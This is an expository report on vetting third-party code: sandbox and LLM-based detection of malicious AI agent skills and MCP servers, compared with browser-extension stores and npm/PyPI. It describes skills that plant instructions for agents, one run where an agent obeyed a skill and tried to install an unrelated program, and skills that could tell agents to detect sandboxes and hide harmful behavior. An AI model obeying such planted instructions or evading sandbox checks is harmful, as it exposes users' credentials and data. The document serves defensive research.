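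SkillSentry next prepares two copies of the test machine. One contains only what the task needs, and the other also has a decoy, such as a credential the task doesn't require. SkillSentry runs the same task on both, with and without the skill. An action counts as a violation only if the skill caused it, it was completed, the skill's files explain it, and the task didn't need it.

The runs without the skill matter because agents do a lot on their own. When Pandey and colleagues compared runs with and without the skill for some of their skills, the agent used the command line and read environment variables every time, even without the skill. When Li and colleagues removed this comparison from SkillSentry, its false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 10%.

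Choosing the right tests matters even more. Without guidance from the skill's files, SkillSentry caught only 2% to 8% of malicious skills, compared with 95% to over 99% for the full system. The unguided version seems to have run on only a few dozen skills per benchmark, judging by the round percentages, but the gap is too large to be chance.

### Following marked dummy secrets

Testers often plant fake credentials to see whether a skill steals them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes putting fake keys in environment variables, settings files and the inputs a skill's documentation requires. If a fake key appears in outgoing traffic, the skill has leaked it. But a simple search of the traffic can miss a key that the skill encoded before sending.

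Ji and colleagues' system, SkillDetonate, tracks the data instead. When anything in the sandbox opens a file listed as sensitive, it receives a unique marker in place of the real contents. SkillDetonate records which program read the marker and treats whatever that program writes afterward as carrying it, even if the program compressed or encrypted the data. The agent also sees only the marker, so if the marker appears in a later command, the data must have come from that file.

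Two fixed rules then decide the verdict. Marked data may go only to addresses on a trusted list, and the skill may write only to permitted folders and may not run programs from untrusted sources. Ji and colleagues also tested the system without data tracking, so that touching a sensitive file or connecting to the network raised an alarm. Detection barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, so data tracking mainly helps to clear harmless skills.

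A tester still has to list which data is sensitive and which servers are trusted. The phone-call skill clawcall would break the first rule only if the tester had marked its key as sensitive and had not listed ClawCall's servers as trusted. The CSV skill's upload would pass unless the tester had marked the user's table as sensitive. Running a skill can show where data went, but not whether the user would have agreed to send it there.

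### Results on attacks

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 attacks from the SkillJect benchmark and two disguised versions of each. It caught 97% of these 450 attacks and flagged 3 of 150 harmless skills (2%). The test left out attacks that work by persuading the user, as the ClawHavoc skills did.

The team also used malicious skills found on public hubs. For comparison, it ran Cisco's scanner and asked a language model directly whether each skill was malicious:

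| Method | As found | First disguised version | Second disguised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Language model asked for a verdict | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% |

SkillDetonate averaged 87% over the three versions and held up when the skills were disguised. But Cisco's scanner caught more of the skills as attackers had published them. The model that only read the skills lost some accuracy on the disguised versions but did far better than the scanner.

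SkillDetonate's 87% recall covers the 622 of 703 skills whose attack the team could reproduce in its sandbox. A hub would have to judge the other 81 too, and if SkillDetonate missed all of them, its recall would be about 77%. The test included no harmless skills from hubs, so the false-positive rate on such skills is unknown.

Truong-Le and colleagues compared kinds of evidence while keeping the same models as judges, on the 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills from their test of skill-scanner:

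| Evidence given to the judge | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill text alone | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Text and static rules | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Text and sandbox run | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Text, static rules and sandbox run | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The sandbox evidence helped the judge catch more attacks and clear 16 harmless skills. Adding static rules alone made the judge too reluctant to call anything malicious, but adding them to the sandbox evidence helped it catch five more skills.

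Some of the improvement may have come from having a more capable model read the skills, rather than from running them. Claude Opus 4.8 operated the sandbox, where it read each skill, skipped dangerous steps and wrote down why. Its notes went to the judge, which was one of several Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to give the judge Claude's opinion of the files without running the skills.

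The choice of skills may also have favored the sandbox. Half of the malicious skills in the team's collection came from MalSkillBench, which includes constructed attacks only if they misbehave when run.

MCP servers have had less testing. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports that a sandbox detected dangerous abilities in all nine servers tested, while static analysis detected them in two. Those two were the only servers written in Python, and the other seven were in JavaScript, so the gap partly reflects which languages the static tool could handle.

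### Few confirmations outside the benchmarks

The sandbox stage of Hossain and colleagues' SkillVetBench upgrades a verdict from "suspicious" to "malicious" only if the record contains concrete evidence of harm. It upgraded only six of the 78 malicious skills, five of them for command injection.

The 8% isn't the share of attacks that sandboxes catch, because a skill entered this stage only if a hub's scanner had also flagged it. ClawHub's scanner flagged 29 of the 78 and VirusTotal 15, so at least 34 apparently never ran. The agent was also mostly GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model that may have failed to carry out attacks that a better agent would have completed.

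One run did reveal behavior that the skill's description concealed. A skill called update is described as checking for new versions of other skills. When Hossain and colleagues asked for a routine version check, the agent, this time Claude Sonnet, tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed only because the agent lacked administrator rights. Two scanners had already marked the skill suspicious, so the run mainly confirmed an existing suspicion.

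Pandey and colleagues come closest to testing a sandbox under the conditions of a hub, because they ran 6,306 of their 6,309 skills whether or not anything looked wrong. Reading the files raised a threat warning for 303 skills and running the skills raised one for 44, but only 11 skills received both. The warnings for the 33 skills that only the sandbox flagged are doubtful, since two of the three kinds of threat it reported were known to cause false alarms. In three runs, a skill tried to send data out in a way the team classed as exfiltration.

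Half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample contained evidence that they could use the command line, but only about one in twelve did so during its session. These figures fit Li and colleagues' finding that unguided runs miss most attacks. Metano Labs, a company that employs several of the researchers, built the scanner, and no outside group has checked its labels.

### Behavior that never appears in the sandbox

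A skill can wait for a date, a particular user or a signal from a server before doing harm. Liu and colleagues found one, Stealth Ops, that downloads its harmful part only outside working hours and on a production machine where it has administrator rights. An ordinary test would meet none of these conditions.

To check how much its one-minute runs had missed, the team also sampled 413 skills that had matched a suspicious pattern but that the runs hadn't confirmed as malicious. In 93.2% of them, reviewers found conditional behavior that the run hadn't triggered. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session.

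If all of the conditional behavior were malicious, about 4% of the skills the team collected would be attacks, not the 0.16% it confirmed. It is unlikely that all of it was, because legitimate programs also contain many steps that run only under certain conditions. But the sandbox couldn't show which conditional steps were malicious.

Most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed contained an instruction that the agent read but didn't follow, so there was no attack to record. A user with a more obedient agent could still be harmed. Other skills did nothing because a server had gone offline or the sandbox lacked an account they needed. Zha and colleagues report the same difficulty with MCP servers, where missing credentials or network services can prevent a sandbox from confirming a real flaw. A clean run of a remote server also covers only the code its operator was using at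 the time.

Attackers can adapt to sandboxes too. Ji and colleagues' disguises changed how skills looked to scanners that read files, so SkillDetonate's steady results don't show how well it would detect skills designed to behave harmlessly during testing. The team expects such skills, and warns that one could include instructions for the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox.

Li and colleagues' system therefore has a separate "unresolved" verdict for skills whose suspicious behavior the tests couldn't reach. A hub that turned "unresolved" into a pass would be treating the tests' failure to reach that behavior as evidence of safety.

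### Judging the records

Running skills in a sandbox reveals far more suspicious signs than actual attacks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* reports that 1,427 of 3,156 skills showed at least one suspicious sign, and people then had to sort through them. A hub would need a model to do most of the sorting, and the model can make the same mistakes when it reads a record of a skill's behavior as when it reads the skill's files.

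Truong-Le and colleagues' system flagged a harmless skill, research-lookup. The skill's behavior in the sandbox scored 27.5, below the cutoff of 35, but the model that weighed the evidence gave the skill 92 and labeled it malware. Its stated reasons were the vendor's own installation command and the use of an API key to log in, although another part of the same report described the installation command as benign.

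When Li and colleagues removed the step that checks the record to confirm whether a suspicious action was completed, SkillSentry's false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 34%.

### The cost of running a whole hub

Running skills doesn't have to cost much more in model fees than reading them. SkillDetonate used about 14,100 tokens per skill, slightly more than skill-scanner used in Yang and colleagues' test. SkillSentry used about 188,000 input tokens per skill on one benchmark, which is within the range used by AI-Infra-Guard, a tool that only reads files.

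Time is a bigger obstacle. SkillDetonate took 153 seconds per skill. At that speed, the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues collected would take about 150 days on one machine, or a day and a half on a hundred. The four million skill files on SkillsMP would take one machine 19 years. Every update to a skill would need another run, and trying more tasks to set off hidden behavior would multiply the total time.

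Liu and colleagues saved time by running only the skills that their first scan flagged, and processed their whole collection in about 72 hours on one server. But this meant that any skill the scan did not flag was never run in the sandbox.

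## How well have browser-extension stores kept malicious extensions out?

Browser-extension stores have vetted strangers' code for over a decade. The largest, the Chrome Web Store, listed 124,094 extensions in February 2023 (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024, *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*). A browser extension may be able to read every page its user opens, including webmail and online banking, so a malicious one can do much the same harm as a malicious agent extension. Google runs both Chrome and its store, and Mozilla does the same for Firefox, so both companies can enforce rules on the user's machine as well as when an extension is submitted.

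### Review before and after publication

A browser extension must list the permissions it needs in a file called the manifest. Some permissions let it use browser functions, such as cookies or downloads, and others name the websites it may access. Chrome blocks most functions that an extension hasn't declared, so reviewers know roughly what it could do at most before reading its code.

According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, every submission goes through the same system of automated and manual checks, however established its developer is. Reviewers look more closely at new developers, new extensions, dangerous permissions and large code changes, and must verify that an extension needs each permission it requests. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks. Google also bans code that is deliberately hard to read.

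In November 2020, Google released Manifest V3, a new manifest format that requires an extension to include all its resources in its package instead of downloading them. Reviewers therefore see the same code that later runs on the user's machine. However, almost 62% of extensions still used the older format in July 2023.

Mozilla relies more on checks after publication. Ordinary versions of Firefox install only extensions that Mozilla has signed, even if the author distributes them elsewhere. Mozilla signs an extension after an automated check, usually within 24 hours, and a person may review the code at any time afterward, according to Mozilla's *Signing and distributing your add-on*. But Mozilla staff told developers, in an email quoted in *Add-on Review Questions*, that a person now reviews extensions with very many users before approval.

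Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* ban extensions from loading code from elsewhere or requesting permissions they don't need. Developers who submit compressed or machine-generated code must also supply the original source and build instructions. Reviewers test whether the extension works as described. An extension may send personal data only after the user has explicitly agreed, which is similar to the rule Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues proposed for skills.

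Both companies can also act against copies that users have already installed. The strength of the response depends on how serious the problem is:

| Browser | Measure | Effect on installed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Warning for a minor violation | They keep running, and the developer usually has 7 to 30 days to fix the problem |
| Chrome | Takedown for a more serious violation | Chrome disables them if the problem remains for several weeks, but users can turn them back on |
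| Chrome | Removal for malware | Chrome disables them and users can't turn them back on |
| Firefox | Rejection after review | They keep running |
| Firefox | Soft block | The user has to confirm before they run |
| Firefox | Hard block | Firefox disables them and users can't override it |

According to its *Add-ons Blocking Process*, Mozilla errs on the side of security when a case isn't clear-cut. It usually gives no advance notice to developers who seem to have broken the rules on purpose. Google doesn't email developers when it removes their extensions as malware, and it withholds the details so that the developers can't learn from them.

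### More code than people can read

Mozilla's reviewers are struggling to keep up. Mozilla's *Important update* tells developers that the number of new extensions and versions has grown by as much as fourfold, that each version contains more code, and that attacks have become more frequent. Only a small percentage of submissions go to manual review, where they wait between three days and five weeks. A Mozilla employee told the developers of an AI extension that part of the growth comes from AI-written code. The developers' first version had passed review in about 30 minutes, but a nearly identical one under a new name had been waiting for days (GPTFlow Team, in *Question regarding review time for GPTFlow Firefox Add-on*).

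Language models could read some of this code, but neither company mentions them when describing its review. Google refers only to "manual and automated systems", and Mozilla to automated validation and malware detection. The same Mozilla employee had tried using AI tools to check compliance with the store's policies. They sometimes wrongly judged that his extension broke the policies, and sometimes missed real violations (*You should make a "How to make an extension" video*). One person's experiments are weak evidence about error rates, but tests of skill reviewers also found both kinds of error.

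### Half within minutes, the rest after a year

The most favorable figures come from Google. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes WebEval, the system Google then used to find malicious extensions, which detected 96.5% of them. Over three years Google found 9,523, nearly 10% of all extensions submitted to the store, and removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. Fewer than 100 extensions escaped immediate detection and went on to infect users. These figures are more than ten years old, and the detection rate counts only malware that someone eventually found.

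If 10% of the items scanned were malicious, a scanner with the error rates of skill-vetter using Qwen3.6 would be right in 62% of its blocks, far more than at the malicious shares usually estimated for hubs. A scanner may therefore be much more precise on new submissions than on an existing catalog, if attackers account for a larger share of submissions.

Later studies of the extensions that got through found much worse results. Hsu and colleagues used an archive of the Chrome Web Store from July 2020 to May 2023 and found 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for containing malware. On average, Google removed them 380 days after their last update. TeleApp stayed in the store the longest, at eight and a half years. The team regards the average as a lower bound on how long the malware was available, because an extension may have been malicious before its last update. But the average could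 be too high for extensions in the older format, which could fetch harmful code from a server long after that update.

*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) covers extensions that Google removed for any violation of its policies. Of these, 59% had stayed in the store for more than a year after the release of the offending version. Google removed 13% within a month of that release and 4% within a week.

The 25-minute and 380-day figures can both be right, because the archive behind the 380-day average records the store once a day and would miss most extensions that Google removed within minutes. The average therefore describes malware that survived the first checks. It also leaves out malware that Google hadn't yet found, and including that would raise the average.

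Google removed about ten malicious extensions a day over the 1,030 days of the study. If each had been in the store for 380 days, the store would have contained about 3,800 at a time, or between 1 in 30 and 1 in 40 of its extensions. This rough estimate assumes that Google removed extensions at a steady rate, but it removed hundreds of near-identical ones in the first days of October 2020.

*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) found a similar share among 5,551 Chrome extensions with AI themes. The team combined warning signs, such as a recent update or code fetched from a server, to choose candidates for manual review. They found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had detected before, or about 1 in 36. Attackers follow trends, as they did on ClawHub, so the share in other categories may be lower.

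Both shares are several times higher than the estimates of 1 in 600 to 1 in 300 for skills, but that doesn't show that Chrome's store is more dangerous than an agent hub. Google has had years to find what it missed, while the skill studies mostly examined months-old hubs once. Google's malware category also includes many extensions that replace the new-tab page, a common way to show ads, whereas Liu and colleagues counted skills they had run and confirmed as malicious.

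### Which extensions survive

The malicious extensions had 280 million users in total, though someone with two of them is counted twice. A few large extensions account for much of the total. Most extensions in the store have fewer than 100 users, but a quarter of the malicious ones had more than 5,000.

Users did not seem to notice the danger. Among extensions with ratings, the median score was 5 out of 5 for harmless ones and 4.997 for those containing malware. Just over half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, so Hsu and colleagues doubt that fake reviews explain much of the similarity.

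Permissions were a better but still unreliable clue. Malicious extensions requested a median of four browser functions and harmless ones a median of one, though both groups requested mostly the same ones. Requests for access to every website were common among harmless extensions. Malicious ones more often listed many specific addresses, and the team suspects that their developers did this to avoid the closer review that a request for every site brings.

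Many malicious extensions are copies. Thirty developers each had more than 100 extensions that Google removed for malware, which is at least 3,000 of the 10,426 malware removals. One of them had 1,041 such removals and still had 434 other extensions in the store in May 2023. According to the Mozilla employee, Chrome requires new publishers to pay with a credit card, but that evidently didn't stop this developer.

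Hsu and colleagues also found nine screenshot extensions with an identical background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in that time. The team concluded that Google's reviewers weren't comparing extensions' code. Across the store, 5,552 extensions that nobody had flagged shared a script with one that Google had removed or researchers had found vulnerable. Some were harmless because they lacked the permissions that the shared code needed to run, but an update to the manifest could add them.

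### A hijacked account

In December 2024, attackers gained access to the developer account of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, and hijacked its browser extension. The same campaign compromised at least 35 extensions, including Cyberhaven's, with about 2.6 million users in total, according to the security company Penligent, citing BleepingComputer. The 2.6 million figure covers the whole campaign, though *Beware EviLLM* (2026) attributes it to the Cyberhaven breach.

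Attackers sent phishing messages to developers and got them to authorize an outside application that could manage their extensions in the Chrome Web Store. The attackers then used this access to publish an update containing code that stole data. Users had chosen an honest extension from an honest developer, and the update came through the official channel. Checking the signature or the publisher's history would have revealed nothing wrong, so only a review of the new code could have stopped the update.

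### Years of good behavior

Other malicious updates come from an extension's own publisher, or from someone who has bought it. Malwarebytes' *Millions of people spied on by malicious browser extensions* (July 2025) described 18 Chrome and Edge extensions that tracked what their users did online. Some had been legitimate for years before an update made them malicious. Several had good reviews and verification badges, and some were featured in the stores.

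The ShadyPanda campaign, reported in December 2025, followed the same pattern. Koi, which also exposed ClawHavoc, has since described at least three campaigns by an actor it calls DarkSpectre. These campaigns used more than 100 Chrome, Edge and Firefox extensions that seemed legitimate before turning malicious, and they infected over 8.8 million users in seven years (HotHardware's *DarkSpectre Malware Campaign Infected 8.8 Million Chrome, Edge & Firefox Users*). By contrast, postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills had been clean for only days.

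A case from July 2026 shows how an extension can pass review just before it becomes malicious. ModHeader, a tool that lets web developers edit the technical headers of their requests, had been available since 2020 and had about 900,000 Chrome users. In *Hidden Exfiltration Capability Discovered in a Trusted, 900,000-User Chrome Web store Extension*, Kelly, Moor and colleagues (2026) found that version 7.0.18 contained a complete system for recording which sites a user visited and uploading the list about once a day.

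The upload was switched off, but a small update could have turned it on without new permissions or any action from the user. Other tracking was already active, including reports to an advertising service whenever someone installed or updated the extension. Users had complained since October 2023 that the extension put advertisements in their search results.

Kelly and colleagues found that the code matched the signature Google gives to files from its store, so the suspicious code had come through the official listing and could not have been added by an impostor. Outside rating services scored the extension as high as 95 out of 100 for security. Their scans would have found permissions that a header editor plausibly needs and no browsing history being sent out. A sandbox run would also have found no browsing history being sent out, as with the skills that wait for a condition before doing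 harm.

Google removed ModHeader from the store on July 10, four days after the analysis. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) warned that people who had already installed it were still at risk. Google can disable an extension in users' browsers, but it apparently hadn't yet done so with ModHeader.

### More cases from 2026

Browser extensions continued to steal data throughout 2026. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes GhostPoster, an operation that reached the Chrome, Edge and Firefox stores. Some of its extensions had been active since 2020. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* reports on a researcher who analyzed network traffic and found extensions sending out browsing data. Some of these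 extensions only exposed the data on insecure connections, although the headline calls them all malicious.

*Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail* (Underhill, 2026) describes extensions that posed as AI assistants. They displayed content from the operators' own servers, so despite the ban on remote code, the operators could change what users saw and what the extensions collected without submitting an update. After Google removed one of the extensions, it was back in the store within two weeks.

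In August 2026, Zanki described extensions that emptied cryptocurrency wallets (*19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*). They reached 80,000 users, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). The largest group of malicious extensions that fall redirected users' searches through servers its operators controlled (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*).

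| Reported | Extensions | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven campaign, December 2024 | at least 35 | about 2.6 million users |
| Tracking extensions, July 2025 | 18 | over 2 million installs |
| GhostPoster, January 2026 | 17 | over 840,000 installs |
| Leaked browsing data, early 2026 | over 300 | over 37 million downloads |
| Fake AI assistants, February 2026 | 30 | over 260,000 users |
| ModHeader, July 2026 | 1 | about 900,000 Chrome users |
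| Wallet and credential theft, August 2026 | 19 | 80,000 users |
| Search redirection, October 2026 | 319 | 13.4 million installs |

The numbers in the last column aren't directly comparable, because Chrome's user count covers only browsers active in the past seven days, while downloads include people who removed the extension long ago. Outside researchers, many of them at companies that sell security products, found most of these extensions. Malware that Google stops at submission rarely makes the news, so these cases show how the stores fail but not how often.

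### What agent hubs lack

The stores have several controls that agent hubs lack or apply only in part:

| Control | Browser stores | Agent hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The browser blocks functions and sites that an extension hasn't declared | A skill typically works with all the access its agent has. ClawHub compares declared access with the skill's content but can't hold the skill to it |
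| Code from elsewhere | Both stores ban it | A skill can send the agent to an outside page, and a remote MCP server runs all its code elsewhere |
| Updates that ask for more | Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees | No agent product whose behavior Ameur and colleagues could determine asks again by default |
| Installed copies | Google and Mozilla can disable them | Users had to delete the Paperclip skills themselves |
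| Review of submissions | Every submission gets at least an automated check | It depends on the hub, and SkillsMP and skills.rest had no scanner in fall 2026 |

Remote removal would be the easiest of these to copy, because an agent could check its installed extensions against a list of known malicious ones. Permissions are harder to copy. A browser can identify which extension is requesting a page or a cookie and refuse. But when an agent follows a skill's instruction to upload a file, it makes the request with its own tools, and its context may also hold the user's instructions and several other skills. The software would have to work out which of them caused the upload before it could apply that skill's limits. A local MCP server is a separate program, so an operating system can restrict it much as a browser restricts an extension.

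The ban on remote code depends on browsers separating code from data, which agents don't do. A browser extension may fetch a weather forecast from a server, and the browser won't run the forecast as a program. An agent reads whatever it fetches as text, and any of that text may contain instructions that the agent follows. An equally strong rule for a skill hub would have to ban skills from sending agents to any outside page, including legitimate documentation.

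Even with these controls, the stores have trouble judging whether an extension's access matches its purpose. ModHeader needed access to every page for its advertised job, and that access would also have let it record the user's browsing. Permissions limit what data an extension can collect but don't determine whether it should send that data anywhere. A model reviewing skills that need credentials would face the same problem.

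Extension stores and skill hubs also both receive mass-produced copies. A single Chrome developer published more than a thousand wallpaper and new-tab extensions, much like the actor behind the template-made skills that Liu and colleagues found. Comparing each submission with packages already removed takes little compute and doesn't require judging intent. Mozilla already removes close copies of extensions it has blocked. Hsu and colleagues recommend sending matches for closer review rather than removing them automatically, because extensions with identical code can be harmless under different permissions.

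## How well have package registries caught malicious packages?

Software developers install strangers' code from package registries, the largest of which are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. A package can include other packages, so one bad release may reach people who have never heard of it. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that npm hosts more than 3.57 million packages, and that installing an average one means implicitly trusting 79 third-party packages. Packages can also include install scripts, which npm has traditionally run with all of the user's privileges during installation, so a malicious package, like a malicious skill, can gain access without having to break in.

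npm and PyPI grew without requiring approval before publication because they were meant to be open and fast. Developers expect to install a release moments after its author uploads it, and no staff could read everything first. GitHub, which runs npm, says the registry receives over 30,000 packages a day. PyPI, which belongs to a nonprofit foundation, gains 700 to 800 new projects a day.

### The malware check that PyPI switched off

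PyPI tried automatic scanning in 2020, and its administrators disabled the checks two years later. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher about what a useful scanner would have to do. Administrators, many of them volunteers, were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. In an average week, PyPI received about 20,000 releases and the administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. Spending one minute on each of those packages would use all of that time and leave none for false alarms.

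The administrators therefore considered even a false-positive rate of 0.01% too high. The study sets the limit at 0.001%, which would mean one false alarm every five weeks. They worried less about missed attacks, because they thought a skilled attacker could always get past a scanner and they mainly wanted help with the steady stream of crude attacks.

Vu and colleagues then ran three rule-based tools on 168 malicious and 2,416 harmless packages. The table shows the share of packages that set off at least one alert when the tools read all the Python files:

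| Packages | PyPI's own checks | OSS Detect Backdoor | Bandit4Mal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 85.7% | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| Harmless, popular | 94.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Harmless, random | 67.8% | 77.2% | 84.6% |

All three tools flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones, probably because popular packages contain far more code. PyPI's checks did best when they read only the setup file, flagging 14.9% of random packages and 58.9% of malicious ones. With 20,000 releases a week, that would still produce about 3,000 alerts a week, or 50 hours of reading at one minute each.

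Security companies and independent researchers outside the registry did the scanning that worked. They scanned PyPI with their own tools, sorted through the false alarms and reported the rest, and got publicity for their discoveries in return.

### Reports, quarantine and removal

PyPI has since made that arrangement more formal. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) describes a new button for reporting a project as malware. Administrators can block installation of a project by quarantining it while they investigate. Reports from trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine automatically. Most reports concern projects that exist only to deliver malware, so administrators can remove the whole project (PyPI, 2024), but they have to take more care with a hijacked release of a legitimate one.

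In 2025, PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days (PyPI, 2025). It does this with one full-time safety employee, a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

Those times start when someone files a report, so they exclude malware that nobody has noticed, which can stay up much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages from a campaign that began in August 2023 and came to light three years later.

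The npm registry itself scans every version. GitHub wrote in April 2026 that hundreds of new packages a day contained malicious code and that a person confirmed each detection before the registry acted. It cited the risk of false positives, as PyPI's administrators had. With 30,000 packages a day, a false-positive rate of 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases.

In July, npm moved its malware scan ahead of publication. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), a new package can now be installed only after a scan, which typically takes about five minutes. The registry then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. Publishers of blocked packages may be able to appeal. Publishers of legitimate tools that resemble malware, such as security-testing software, have to declare them and describe their intended use.

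OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but points out that npm has published neither a catch rate nor a false-positive rate. It also argues that npm must be blocking packages automatically, because five minutes is too short for human review. That doesn't quite follow, because five minutes may be the usual wait for packages that raise no alarm, and npm can still hold doubtful ones for a person to review. Attackers have no reason to declare their packages, so the new paperwork falls on honest authors.

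The scan has already missed an easy case. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the security company Aikido found four new npm packages containing a worm payload from an attack in May. The payload's hash had not changed, so checking it against a list of known malware would have been enough to stop it.

### Counting malicious packages

Counts of malicious packages vary even more than counts of malicious skills. GitHub's advisory database published 7,197 malware advisories in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reports that the security company Sonatype counted over 454,600 new malicious packages that year across several registries. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* attributes most of the increase to one automated campaign late in the year. A single account can publish 150,000 junk packages in days, so the yearly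 total is a poor measure of how many people were at risk.

The share of uploads that are malicious is more useful for comparing registries with agent hubs. *MalGuard* (2025), which presents a detector for PyPI, collected all 64,348 packages uploaded between December 21, 2024 and January 28, 2025, and confirmed 113 as malicious, or about 1 in 570. The true share is higher, since the detector must have missed some. The measured share is close to the 1 in 600 that Liu and colleagues found for skills.

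### Hours of exposure, with many downloads

In 2018, a new maintainer took over event-stream, a JavaScript package with nearly two million downloads a week, and added code that stole from Bitcoin wallets. Nobody noticed for almost two months. Attacks on popular packages now tend to be discovered much sooner, but they also spread faster.

In early September 2025, attackers phished the npm account of an open-source contributor and altered several packages. The maintainers noticed within hours, according to Decipher (2025). The Shai-Hulud worm followed in mid-September. It searched each infected machine for passwords and access keys, published what it found in a public GitHub repository, and used stolen credentials to add itself to every other package it could reach. News sites were covering it by September 17, so it spread unnoticed for a few days at most. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei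 and colleagues (2026) report that the first wave reached more than 1,150 packages. A second wave ten weeks later reached another 796 and exposed about 14,000 secrets from 487 organizations.

The best-timed case is from 2026. An API token leaked through a compromised component of Trivy, a security scanner that two Python projects used when building their software. Attackers used this access to publish malicious versions of both projects, litellm and telnyx, which collected credentials and sent them away. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the timeline:

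| | litellm | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

Users alerted PyPI to litellm, sending 13 reports. For telnyx, trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine. The automatic quarantine took longer than the manual response to litellm, perhaps because the system waits for several reports.

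People and automated systems downloaded the malicious litellm about 119,000 times in the two and a half hours it was online. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of litellm installations fetched the newest version. A fast response therefore limits the damage from a compromised popular package but can't prevent it.

In August 2026, a Shai-Hulud variant called ChainDrop started from keyv, a storage library with over 100 million weekly downloads. The Russian-language *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. Security companies published analyses within about a day. The attack began a week after npm announced pre-publication scanning, but the announcement gave no start date, so it's unclear whether the malicious releases were scanned.

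### Tests of language models on packages

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of language models as package reviewers. In their system, SocketAI, the model writes reports on a file, each with a malware score between 0 and 1. It then criticizes those reports, picks the best one and improves it.

SocketAI was tested on 5,115 npm packages, 2,180 of them malicious. With GPT-4, it reached 99% precision and an F1 score of 97%, which implies a recall of about 95%. With GPT-3.5, it reached 91% precision and an F1 score of 94%, which implies a recall of about 97%. But the test left out large packages to save money. Analyzing 1,000 files cost $10.50 with GPT-3.5 and $130 with GPT-4.

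The security company Socket was already using SocketAI on about 17 million package versions per quarter. If these had as many files on average as the packages in the test, running GPT-4 on every file would have cost about $8 million a quarter. Companies therefore use cheaper models or screen files first. In the test, screening with static rules cut the number of files the model had to read by 77.9% and the cost of GPT-4 by 76.1%. Accuracy is hard to measure in production, according to Zahan and colleagues, because nobody knows which packages the system missed, and registries often acknowledge a report without confirming that the package was malicious.

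Guo and colleagues later tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. The table shows four of them. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall:

| Detector | Method | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj | Flags sensitive operations | 98.7% | 50.4% | 85.5% |
| GuardDog | Rules that trace data through code | 89.9% | 97.0% | 2.5% |
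| SocketAI, rebuilt from the paper | GPT-4.1 mini, three stages | 44.4% | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | GPT-4.1 mini with examples of known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% | 1.5% |

SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same model, but IntelGuard's recall was 49 points higher. SocketAI told the model to challenge its own findings, and the model then dropped correct ones, as the agents reviewing skills often did. SocketAI also read at most 20 files per package. IntelGuard instead gave the model similar cases from a library built from over 8,000 reports on past attacks, and asked it whether the code fit the package's stated purpose.

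IntelGuard's advantage may be smaller against new kinds of attack, because its library helps most when an attack resembles an old one. GuardDog did almost as well without a model and took 2.55 seconds per package, versus 146 for SocketAI. GuardDog's recall may be somewhat overstated, because the team used it and another tool to find the code that the team's experts then judged.

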